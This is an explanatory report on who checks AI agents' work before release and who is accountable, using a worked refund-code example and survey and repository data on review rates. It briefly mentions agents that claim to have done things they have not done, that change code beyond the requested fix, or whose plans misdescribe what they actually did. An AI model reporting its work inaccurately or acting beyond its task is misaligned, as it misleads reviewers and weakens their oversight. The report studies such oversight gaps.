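# Who checks the work of AI agents before release, and who answers for it

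## What does checking an agent's work before release involve?

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task over several steps and uses tools to change files, records or other systems. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers, draft reports and make payments. Checking an agent's work before release means that a person or another program examines the work before it takes effect outside the agent's workspace, while someone can still stop or change it.

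Experts have not agreed on a definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, instead describes agents as systems that commonly plan, decide and act over multiple steps towards a user's goal, with some independence. It also separates an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it chooses its own steps. The same model can run an agent that can only read files or one that can issue refunds, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and carries out its commands.

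### Three activities called "evaluation"

The word "evaluation" covers three activities, and only the third is a check of an agent's work before release. First, the company that trained a model tests it before launch to learn what it can do and how it might misbehave. Second, a team that has built an agent on that model tries the agent out on sample tasks, with its instructions, tools and permissions in place. Third, somebody looks at one particular output, such as a code change or an email, and decides whether it may go out.

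Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, explains how to test a configured agent. The team writes tasks with defined inputs and success criteria, runs each task several times, and scores every attempt with graders, which may be code, another model or a person. In one example, a support agent handles a frustrated customer's refund request. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less and sent a confirmation, while a model judges whether it showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Anthropic distinguishes the agent's report from the outcome, so if an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader should look for the reservation in the database.

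A good score on such tests does not guarantee that a particular output is right, partly because agents' results vary from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials, whose chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Even an agent that succeeded 99% of the time would get about ten tasks in a thousand wrong, and a reviewer could not tell from the success rate which ten.

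The score may be misleading. Anthropic warns of false confidence when test tasks do not match real use, and graders also make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research results. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Those faults lowered the model's score, but a lax grader could just as easily inflate it.

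Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing agent risks that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, point out that an agent's behavior may change after its deployer approves it if the agent retains information across sessions and takes in outside material. The agent's permissions matter too. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give the example of a model that does well on a benchmark while its harness grants credentials too broadly.

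Testing an agent helps its deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to work) decide how much checking a given kind of output needs. Bengio and colleagues favour relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. A deployer that does this accepts some errors in the outputs it releases unread.

People whose own name is on the work tend to treat checking it as a job in itself. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria in 2023. The interviewees used AI to draft material rather than to act, and by their accounts drafting was rarely the hard part. The effort went into what the researchers call release work: verifying a draft against professional standards, finding real sources where the AI's references failed, and deciding what not to delegate at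 all. In such firms the person using the tool often also bears the risk to the firm's reputation, which is a strong reason to check, while in larger organisations the user and the person bearing that risk can be different people.

### A refund rule, from request to release

In a hypothetical example, an online shop has been refunding returned items at list price, so customers who used a discount code get back more than they paid. A developer asks a coding agent to base refunds on the price the customer paid. The agent finds and edits the relevant code, runs the existing tests, adds a test of its own and opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes that others can inspect. A second developer reads the changed lines and approves them. Someone then merges the pull request into the shop's shared code, and the release system puts the new version on the live site, where the new rule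 applies from the next return.

Suppose the agent made one mistake. A customer bought a coat for £80 and a scarf for £20, with £20 off the whole order, and paid £80. She then returns the coat. The shop's finance team wrote a policy that spreads discounts in proportion to price, but the policy was not in the request. Under that policy, £16 of the discount applies to the coat, so the refund should be £64. The agent's code splits the discount equally between the items and refunds £70. A customer who returns only the scarf gets £10 instead of £16, and one who returns both gets the correct £80. The existing tests pass because they cover only full returns and orders without a discount. The agent's new test also passes because the agent based it on the same misreading. This is a silent defect, an error that gets through the automatic checks and gives no visible sign.

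According to *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026), the usual automated checks on a code change establish that the syntax is correct, the program builds, the style rules hold and the existing tests pass. These checks don't establish whether the tests are sufficient or whether the change matches what anybody intended. Shi and DiFranzo see a related weakness when an agent runs the tests it finds in the repository (the store of shared code), because the maker and the checker then work from the same material. They argue that independent validation may need tests the agent cannot alter, a separate security review, or a person who reads the changed lines rather than the agent's summary.

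Nobody in the example sees the whole of it.

| Role | In the example | What they can see | What they may not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | The developer who set the task | The request, the pull request, the test results | The finance team's policy |
| Reviewer | The second developer | The changed lines, the test results, the agent's summary | The policy, unless someone attaches it |
| Approver | The second developer again, under a rule that requires one approval | The same material as the reviewer | The same gaps |
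| Deployer | The shop | Policy, complaints and refund totals, spread across departments | How the model's developer trained and tested it |
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | Results of its own tests | The shop's policy and the effect of this change |

IMDA's fuller version of this chain also includes companies that supply platforms, tools and finished agents, and one organisation may fill several roles.

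Reviewing and approving are separate acts, even when one person does both. The reviewer forms a view of the change, and the approver allows it through. GitHub, a company that hosts code and sells a coding agent called Copilot, explains in *Review output from Copilot* that if a repository requires approvals, an approval from the person who requested Copilot's pull request does not count, so another reviewer must approve it. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced an option, off by default, that lets GitHub's automated reviewer submit an approval that counts towards the requirement. A diagram of the procedure cannot show whether anyone reads the change closely or whom the organisation has named to do so.

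The pull request is a natural point to wait for review, since customers notice nothing until the shop merges and releases the change. But Shi and DiFranzo observe that review at this stage comes too late if the agent's test run has already called an outside service, exposed a password or altered a shared copy of the code. If the shop's tests had used its live payment account, real refunds could have gone out before the reviewer opened the pull request. After release, the shop can restore the old code quickly, but that does not recover the extra £6 on each coat.

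### Actions that do not wait

The same shop might have a second agent that reads customers' complaints, issues refunds and emails replies. This agent's output takes effect as soon as it calls the payment or email tool, so no draft waits for review unless the deployer builds a queue. Shi and DiFranzo note that a checkpoint placed after the payment or message records consent too late, and that the remedy may then have to be compensation because the action can't be rolled back.

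IMDA advises organisations to require human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. It also advises this for high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its remit. For a retail order, Shi and DiFranzo would show the approver the exact items, the final price and any restrictions, since "shall I proceed?" alone may not give the approver enough information. They oppose requiring approval for every click because that would defeat the purpose of delegating.

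Deployers can have people check an agent's work at four points, which give quite different protection. When each action needs approval, the agent pauses until a person says yes or no. In practice, one approval may cover many actions. IMDA describes the default settings of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent: reading files needs no approval, permission to edit files lasts for the session, and permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) can be permanent for that project or command, although a suspicious variant triggers a new request.

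In a review of finished work, the reviewer lets the agent run to the end and then examines the whole result, as with a pull request. This takes less of the reviewer's time and shows how the parts fit together, but it works only if the agent's earlier steps had no outside effects.

Sampling means checking only some of an agent's outputs. If the shop reads one reply in twenty before sending it, it can stop errors in the replies it reads from going out and estimate how common errors are in the rest. Sampling after the replies are sent provides only the estimate. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week to learn how an agent fails, but acknowledges that coverage is inconsistent and the method does not scale.

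Monitoring live results after release can limit the damage from an error, but it does not count as a check before release. It can reveal problems that no one thought to test for, though Anthropic notes that these reach users first. It also depends on what the deployer measures. An alarm on the shop's average refund would miss the faulty discount rule if customers returned equal numbers of coats and scarves, because the £6 overpayments and £6 underpayments would cancel out.

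### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility for a task is the duty to carry it out. In the example, the second developer is responsible for reviewing the pull request. Accountability, which everyday speech treats as nearly the same thing, concerns what she owes other people for how she did the review. The standard definition comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European Union government. It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a manager, a court or an audit office, and the consequences might be a fine or only a damaged reputation.

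Scholars disagree about whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition. Some think reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens includes it because he thinks the possibility of consequences, even if no one imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from merely supplying information. For the same reason, he does not count transparency as accountability, since an organisation can open its records without any particular forum having to examine them.

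Shi and DiFranzo argue that a log of an agent's actions can serve as evidence before a forum but does not create one. They reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or action records, 6 a checkpoint before a consequential action, 4 an independent validator, and 1 a way for people to challenge an action. One researcher did the main coding. The systems may also have unpublished controls, so the counts measure what outsiders can see, not how well organisations control their agents.

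An agent fits poorly into the role of actor in Bovens's account of accountability. It can generate an explanation on request, but a forum cannot fine it or damage its career. IMDA accordingly holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Bovens describes accountability as mainly retrospective, but he adds that anticipating it also affects how people act. A reviewer who expects questions later has a reason to read carefully.

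Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear punishment for it. If the law requires the shop to pay the scarf's buyer her missing £6, the shop is liable, even if its directors never saw the code and the reviewer did everything her manager asked.

An accountability gap exists when a consequential output takes effect and no single identified person had the duty, the evidence and the power to stop it. In the refund example, the second developer had the duty to review and the power to refuse, but she did not have the discount policy. The finance team had the policy but no part in the review. The gap existed even though everyone followed the procedure. If the second developer had been given the policy and missed the discrepancy, the check would still have failed, but the shop could have asked her about it.

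Romanchuk and Bondar describe a related problem they call a responsibility vacuum, in which a decision takes effect although nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. They attribute this to volume. Approval can rest on understanding as long as agents produce changes that need approval no faster than reviewers can properly understand them. But agents working in parallel can increase their output almost without limit, while review capacity grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers. Once output far exceeds that capacity, they argue, reviewers rely on signals that are quick to check, such as passed tests. The argument is conceptual, and they don't measure where the threshold lies. They also point out that the system records the same approval whether the reviewer studied the change or only saw that the tests had passed, which makes it hard to establish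 later what happened.

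## How much of what agents produce is checked before release?

Nobody has measured how much of agents' work is checked across all the kinds of work they do. The best evidence comes from software, where most teams say in surveys that a person reads most AI-written code before it goes into the product. In open-source projects, though, only about a quarter of the agent-written changes that get merged show any sign of attention from someone other than the requester. For refunds, emails, reports and other work, there are only a few small studies and several polls by companies that sell tools for supervising AI.

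### What software teams report

LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs events for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey. Kerner (2026) reports in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…* that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

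The 82% is a share of respondents, and the share of code that somebody read could be quite different, since "most" can mean anything over half. If each respondent stands for the same amount of AI-written code and answered accurately, people read between about 41% and 91% of it. The low figure assumes that the 82% read just over half of their code and the others read none. The high figure assumes that the 82% read all of theirs and the others read half. The reader may also have been the person who asked the agent for the change, since "developers" includes that person.

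Some of that reading is shallow. In the same survey, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A reviewer who made only those checks would have approved the faulty refund rule described earlier, because its tests passed. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the wider system and how much damage it could do. 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look.

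In LeadDev's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation relies on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Since 82% and 47% add up to 129%, at least 29% of respondents gave both answers, assuming the same people answered both questions. In those organisations, the agent's review is in addition to a person's, at least for most of the code. Most respondents (74%) said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, but this doesn't catch errors the tool misses.

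Few of these organisations could say whether their reviews work. Only 14% of respondents reported clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Another 42% said their organisation applies its guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said it leaves the decision to each team. While 30% said their organisation tracks how many tokens (the units of text by which AI companies bill) its AI tools use, 22% said it tracks escaped defects, which are errors found only after release. About a quarter track no review metrics, so their answers about how much code gets read are presumably impressions.

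CodeRabbit benefits if customers believe that human reviewers are overloaded, and several of the results support that belief. Half the respondents said that each developer now opens at least 25% more pull requests than before the organisation adopted AI coding tools, 67% said pull requests have grown, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A high rate of manual review also supports CodeRabbit's sales argument. The answers may still be accurate, but the company's interest in them is a reason to want records as well.

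Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk, low-impact changes go out without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and an engineer who releases risky changes without asking for a review must send changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. A change can therefore go unread because of a deliberate policy, and a survey that measures only how much code people read can't distinguish such a policy from neglect.

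Other vendors' surveys report more alarming figures. A newsletter article, Engineering Leadership's *96% Engineers Don't Fully Trust AI Output, Yet Only 48% Verify It*, takes its figures from a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. The gap between this 48% and LeadDev's 82% may arise because developers describing their own habits admit to lapses that managers describing a whole team never see. Someone who checks most changes but not all of them could also answer a question about verifying either way.

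TestMu AI's *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026) is a press release from a company that sells AI tools for software testing. A team counts toward the 81% after one such merge, even if it understood every other change it merged that year. The same team could also count toward LeadDev's 82%, since people can read code without fully understanding it.

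### What public code repositories record

GitHub keeps a public history of each pull request in an open-source project, including who commented, who approved and when somebody merged it. Researchers can count these actions without relying on people's memory or honesty.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). They found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% had only AI agents as reviewers, and a person visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

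The comparison with human developers gives a different picture from the 61% alone, which suggests that people approve agents' work with little checking. Duma and colleagues also looked at the repositories for which they had pull requests by both agents and people, and the percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, repositories with both | People's pull requests, repositories with both |
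|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed by AI only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| At least one person took part | 16% | 30% | 31% |

Where agents and people work side by side, agents' pull requests are slightly more likely than people's to have a recorded review. AI reviewers account for the difference. The chance that a person took part in reviewing is almost the same, at 30.1% for agents' pull requests and 30.8% for people's.

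The high overall figure comes from the other repositories. Subtracting the shared repositories leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, of which 74% had no recorded review and only 10% had a human participant. Duma and colleagues did not investigate how these repositories differ from the shared ones. Many may be small projects where one developer works with an agent and has no colleague to review the work. But the dataset contains only a sample of human-written pull requests, so some of these repositories probably have several human contributors.

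The true share that a person evaluated could be higher or lower than 30%, because not every human comment is a review and some reviewers leave no comment. In the shared repositories, 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting failure, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. The researchers classified most of the rest as human review, which included detailed criticism of the code but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). They had tried to separate remarks about procedure from real evaluation but gave up because the two overlapped too much. They also counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had read and approved it.

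The count also includes pull requests that nobody merged. When a project ignores an agent's proposal, nobody reads it, but it also never takes effect. Merged changes matter more here, and Agarwal, Miller and colleagues counted those.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies what practitioners write about code review, but it began with GitHub records. The researchers sampled 3,000 repositories that had at least ten stars and had received pull requests from both agents and people between May and November 2025. They retrieved 2,860 of these and collected their histories up to February 2026, totaling more than 2.5 million pull requests.

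In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for human-written pull requests, which stayed at around 14% throughout. Over the same months, the share of repositories that merged all their agent-written pull requests without review fell from 34% to 13%.

The trend is encouraging, but it comes from a sample, and the data don't show what caused it. Part of the fall could be due to a shift in which projects or agents produced most of the pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues also cite Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers of agents' code approved more and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more changes are getting some attention but each is getting less.

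Merge times only partly support that interpretation. The median agent-written pull request in Agarwal and colleagues' sample took about 20 minutes from opening to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. The median for people's pull requests rose from about five hours to eight, so the gap narrowed from more than tenfold to roughly threefold. These times include waiting, so they do not measure how long anyone spent reading. Half of the agents' pull requests still drew no review comments, compared with 38% of people's.

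Projects that merge some work without review skip review more often for some kinds of change than for others. Among agents' pull requests, 69% of changes to tests, 41% of refactoring (reorganising code without meaning to change what it does) and 25% of bug fixes went unreviewed. For people's pull requests, the rate varied only between 8% and 14%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects save their attention for the changes they consider risky. That is sensible if test changes are low-risk, but a faulty test does its damage later, when it lets faulty changes pass. In the refund example, a team that left test changes unread could not have spotted the agent's mistaken test.

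### How the same work gives different percentages

Suppose the agents at the online shop in the earlier example open 100 pull requests in a month. The shop closes 20 of them without comment and merges 80. Nobody looks at 8 of the merged changes. Only the developer who gave the agent the task reads and comments on another 32. Colleagues read the remaining 40, approving 20 without comment and commenting on the other 20.

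Four different statements can describe the same month at the shop. A researcher who counts comments on every change the agents opened will report that 48% had no review (the 20 closed, the 8 unread and the 20 silent approvals). A researcher who looks only at merged changes, and knows about the silent approvals, will report 10%. Another who looks for a colleague's comment on each merged change will find none on 75% of them. A manager at the shop can truthfully tell LeadDev that developers manually review most AI-written code.

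The published figures differ in the same ways:

| Source | What it counts | What passes for a human check | Share with a human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Agents' pull requests, merged or not | A recorded comment by a person | 16% (30% in repositories with both kinds of author) |
| Agarwal and colleagues, February 2026 | Agents' merged pull requests, all projects pooled | Any recorded human review, including the requester's | About 88% |
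| Agarwal and colleagues, average project | Agents' merged pull requests, whole period | The same | 66% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, average project | Agents' merged pull requests, whole period | Participation by someone other than the requester | 25% |
| LeadDev, in Kerner | Survey respondents | Saying that developers manually review most or all AI code | 82% of respondents |

The gap between 88% and 66% comes from how the figures are averaged and which months they cover. The higher figure pools all pull requests merged in the last month, so projects with more merges count for more. The lower figure averages the projects' individual rates, giving each project equal weight, and covers the whole period, including the months when teams skipped most reviews. If one project merges 990 agent-written changes and leaves 90 unread, and another merges 10 and reads none, the pooled unread rate is 10%,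 but the average of the two projects' rates is about 55%.

The pooled figure is a better guide to the chance that a given merged change was unreviewed, and the average is more informative about how projects behave, but neither describes the typical project very well. In every month, the median project merged almost none of its agents' work without review, so the unreviewed changes come from a minority of projects that often skip review.

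#### Whether the requester counts

The largest disagreement concerns the person who asked for the work. In the average project in Agarwal and colleagues' sample, that person was the only human to examine 40.1% of merged agent pull requests. The author was the only person in the discussion for 21.5% of human-written ones. Another 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's had no human review at all, so no second person appeared in about 75% of agents' work and 52% of people's.

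That calculation treats the agent as a tool and the requester as the author. The result reverses if the agent is treated as the author and the requester as an independent reader. On that basis, about 66% of agents' merged work had an independent reader, compared with 48% of people's. Agarwal and colleagues consider both treatments defensible.

For catching errors, a requester who reviews an agent's code is probably somewhere between an author and an independent reviewer. The requester did not write the code and may well notice a mistake in how the agent carried out the task. But requesters are badly placed to see what their own request left out, and they usually want the task finished. GitHub's approval rule for Copilot treats the requester as an author. LeadDev's respondents also did so when asked about a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges. 48% would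 hold the requester accountable for how the change behaves in production, while 14% named the approver.

In the average project, roughly half of human-written changes were added without a visible second participant, so agents' work can match the human rate without an independent colleague reading all of it.

#### Reading that leaves no trace

A count of comments misses some reviews, because a developer may review an agent's changes before the pull request exists or approve them later without writing anything. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence of how much goes unrecorded. They inspected 353 rejected agent pull requests and found no observable reason for the decision in a third of them, which a person or an automatic rule had closed without explanation.

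Peralta and colleagues also inspected 364 merged agent pull requests. In 79%, they saw neither feedback followed by a revision nor corrections by a reviewer. Someone may still have read these pull requests, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has no changes to request. The result depended heavily on the agent. Reviewers gave feedback on, or added their own code to, 29 of 49 merged pull requests by GitHub's Copilot but only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. The researchers suspect that the projects' habits explain some of this difference, so it isn't a reliable measure of which agent is better.

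Their sample came from AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests that Duma and colleagues also used. They started with 11,048 closed pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars and dropped 1,249 because no person had commented on them, which implies that people had commented on 89%. Duma and colleagues found human participation in 16%. More popular repositories may get more attention, and closed pull requests have at least had a decision. Those two differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the teams probably also counted human comments differently. Until someone reconciles the two percentages, neither is safe to quote without its definition.

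#### Public projects and companies

The GitHub studies cover public repositories, whereas LeadDev's respondents answered for their organisations. A company can require a colleague's approval before any merge and usually has colleagues available to review, but it also has deadlines and managers who want faster delivery. None of these studies compares what a company says about its reviews with its own records, so LeadDev's 82% could be accurate for companies even though open-source histories show less review.

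Labelling work as human or agent is a problem in both settings. Agarwal and colleagues identify agents by account names, branch names and similar signs, and they warn that code written with AI help may appear under a person's name. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from their human group after finding that agents had made them. As developers use agents more, a "human" baseline will include more work that an agent wrote and a person submitted. The two rates may then converge partly because the groups contain the same kind of work.

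### Agents that do other work

There is no equivalent of GitHub's public history for agents outside software, so researchers have to ask the people who build or use them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 described agents in production or pilot use. The most common fields were finance and banking, technology, and corporate services.

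Of the 86 practitioners in a survey by Pan and colleagues, 31 answered a question about how their deployed agents are evaluated. Human evaluation was among the methods named for 23 of those 31 systems (74%), while 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. The paper reports that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show which one they relied on most. Even a random sample of 31 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and these respondents came from agent-related events, an online course and professional networks.

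The survey figure also combines experts' ratings of agents still in development with checks before release, in which a person approves each action.

The interviews describe such checks in more detail. One team's agent suggests fixes for problems in live systems, and engineers carry them out. Another agent investigates incidents and writes bug reports, but cannot change the live system. At least two teams, including one whose agent prepares requests for medical insurance approval, have a model score its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest. This saves experts a lot of time, but most high-confidence responses, some of which may be wrong, go out without expert review.

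Pan and colleagues also report that 68% of deployed agents carry out at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% fewer than five, based on 60 answers. This shows that most of the agents worked only briefly without human intervention in 2025, but it doesn't measure how often people approved the work, because an intervention might be an expert's sign-off or just the user's next message. A customer service agent could issue a refund at its third step, then wait for the customer to reply, and it would count as an agent that stops after three steps. The researchers describe their findings as evidence of how practitioners work and caution against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The data are also more than a year old.

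The consulting firm McKinsey has asked the most direct question about how much AI output people check. Its 2025 report, *The state of AI*, draws on 1,491 responses from 101 countries. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees review everything it produces before use, for example before a customer sees a chatbot's answer. A similar share said employees check 20% or less. Respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say people review everything.

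The July 2024 survey covered generated content such as text and images, so it is weak evidence about agents that make payments or change records. The 2026 edition, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), draws on a survey of 1,719 people in May and June but reports no comparable figure. It reports instead whether organisations have determined how and when a person needs to check a model's output. Organisations that profit most from AI were more likely to have done so, but having such a rule doesn't show how much an organisation checks. A newer figure would have been especially useful because the share of large companies that had moved beyond pilots with agents rose from 27% to 40% over the same year.

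#### Polls by companies that sell oversight

Zapier, which sells software that connects business applications and can pause an automated task until a person approves it, commissioned a survey of 518 US executives in July 2026. In the survey, 26% said their company approves every AI action that is feasible to review manually, 29% said people approve most actions, 30% said people step in only for high-stakes actions, and 15% said AI runs without human approval (Gillespie, 2026, *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*).

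A company that finds it feasible to review very little can still choose the strictest answer, that it approves every feasible action. Zapier also limited its sample to companies with at least 100 employees and a written AI policy, and companies without a policy may well check less.

Among the executives, 79% would let AI update a customer's record without telling them first, and 60% would let it approve a budget item under $1,000. About half said their company considers whether an action can be undone when deciding whether to require approval. These answers suggest that if unreviewed work is common, much of it consists of small, reversible actions. They don't establish this, because the executives described what they would accept rather than what agents had done.

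JumpCloud, which sells software for managing access to company systems, reports that the share of organisations requiring human review before high-risk AI actions fell from 40% to 25% in six months (Krishna, 2026, *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI*). The share allowing such actions with no human review rose from 11% to 26%, and 44% rely on automated review after the action. If these are alternative answers to one question, as the later figures' total of 95% suggests, about 70% of the organisations let agents take high-risk actions without prior human review.

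Krishna doesn't describe the sample or give the wording of the question. An earlier report in the series, JumpCloud's *Q1 2026 IT Trends* (2026), surveyed 825 IT leaders in the US and UK at organisations with 200 to 2,500 employees. If the starting figure came from that survey, it dates from September 2025, and the change took longer than six months. A different mix of respondents could also explain part of the 15-point fall.

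JumpCloud's own numbers do not support the headline of its announcement, *New Study* (2026), which claims that most organisations have abandoned human oversight of AI. In the earlier survey, only 40% required prior human review of high-risk actions, so most organisations had no such requirement to abandon.

Zapier's and JumpCloud's results are also hard to reconcile. In Zapier's survey, 85% of executives said people approve at least the high-stakes actions. In JumpCloud's figures from the same month, 25% of organisations require human review before high-risk actions. Zapier surveyed only companies with an AI policy, which might explain some of the gap. Executives may also be describing what the policy requires, while IT staff know which approvals the systems enforce. Both vendors benefit from concern about unsupervised agents, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain why one figure is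 more than three times the other. Neither figure is a reliable estimate until someone publishes the questions side by side and compares the answers with logs.

Glean, which sells an AI assistant for workplaces, reports that 69% of people who use AI admit to having delivered AI-generated work that they had not reviewed, did not fully understand or could not defend. This group includes both people who never opened a report and people who read it carefully but would struggle to defend one paragraph. The figure suggests that lapses are widespread, but it does not measure how much work goes out unread.

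A better answer would require a company's own records. For refunds, those records would need to show every payment an agent made, whether a person opened the case before the money was sent, and what information that person had. Some deployers must already have most of this in their payment and approval logs. Without access to such records, outsiders can describe how particular workers check AI drafts, as Abdulhamid and colleagues did in Kenya and Nigeria, but they cannot determine what share of agents' refunds, emails or reports anyone looks at before they go out.

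## Who inside an organisation is responsible for the check?

Organisations follow no common rule about who must check an agent's work. Several technology companies make one developer responsible for each piece of agent-written code, but they choose that developer in different ways. Some also release low-risk changes without human approval. In other companies, nobody clearly owns the agents.

The person named on a change can check it only if they have time to examine the work, enough knowledge to judge it, the relevant evidence (such as the shop's discount policy in the refund example) and the power to refuse the change. Few of the arrangements in use give one person all four.

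### The person who asked for the work

Amazon tells developers who use its coding agent, Kiro, that they are responsible for any code released under their name, whoever or whatever wrote it. It suggests that they read the agent's output line by line at first. Because this becomes impractical as the amount of code grows, it then advises them to build an AI reviewer to do part of the reviewing. The developers are still responsible for all of the code, even though they read less of it.

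Many reviewers also want a person to take responsibility for each change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Before they start a detailed review, 42% want evidence that a known human will maintain the code, and 32% look for an explicit statement of ownership. LeadDev's respondents were far more likely to hold the requester accountable than the approver.

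The person who asked for the code knows what it is for and can reject it, but may not understand it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers work. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. This developer had time to read the code and the power to reject it, but didn't know the language well enough to check it thoroughly.

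Other interviewees were short of time. When a developer asks an agent to fix one fault, the agent may also change other parts of the code, so the developer has to reread all of it. Several interviewees took the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it had done, or treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Neither habit would have caught the refund error, because the agent's plan and its new test could both rest on the same misreading.

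One interviewee, a developer, approved every line of serious work. Colleagues in meetings had to make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. The developer seems to have checked the code more because they expected questions than because of any formal rule.

### The person who merges it

GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* says the developer who clicks "Merge" is accountable for AI-written code. GitHub also tells developers that they are responsible for code once they commit it (record it in the project's history). The person who commits the code and the person who merges it may be different, and each could assume that the other has read the change closely. In some teams the author merges after a colleague approves, so the rule about merging can leave out the reviewer.

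Whoever merges a change has the clearest power to refuse it, since it goes no further until they act. Finding time to check it is harder. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 78% of respondents said that more pull requests need review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. One respondent complained that a change that saves its author ten minutes can take the reviewer an hour.

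About 65% of reviewers said a vague or generic AI-written description makes them more likely to postpone or skip a review, and 51% said the same of very large changes that nobody has split into parts. The researchers recruited participants largely through public projects, where a maintainer can leave a stranger's proposal unopened. An employee whose manager is waiting for the change may find it harder to put off or skip the review.

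In an article from about 2025, GitHub assumed that a person would click the merge button. When an agent or an automatic rule merges the change instead, the article's answer no longer identifies who is responsible for the check.

### The owner of the system, or an expert in the subject

Another approach is to send each change to the code owner, the person or group responsible for the part of the code it affects. Anthropic advises teams that use its AI reviewer to keep requiring approval from a code owner. The technical lead sets the threshold for human involvement, and the AI's findings alone cannot approve or block a change.

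Harjot Gill of CodeRabbit would decide who checks a change based on how it could fail and how much damage it could do, regardless of who wrote it. He told Kerner that changes to payment logic, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area. Some practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues want similar rules. Of the 171 usable proposals for a team guideline in the survey, 15% involved sending risky changes to a particular owner or department, such as by requiring legal approval for AI-written wording on sensitive subjects.

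Under Gill's rule, the faulty refund change would have gone to the engineer who owns the shop's payment code. That engineer would know the code better than the second developer did, but might not know the discount policy either. Someone in finance would know the policy but probably couldn't read the code. An expert's approval is worth much more when the evidence is in a form the expert can judge, so the shop could show her what the new code refunds in a few typical cases: £70 for the coat alone, £10 for the scarf alone and £80 for both. She would see at once that the first figure should be £64.

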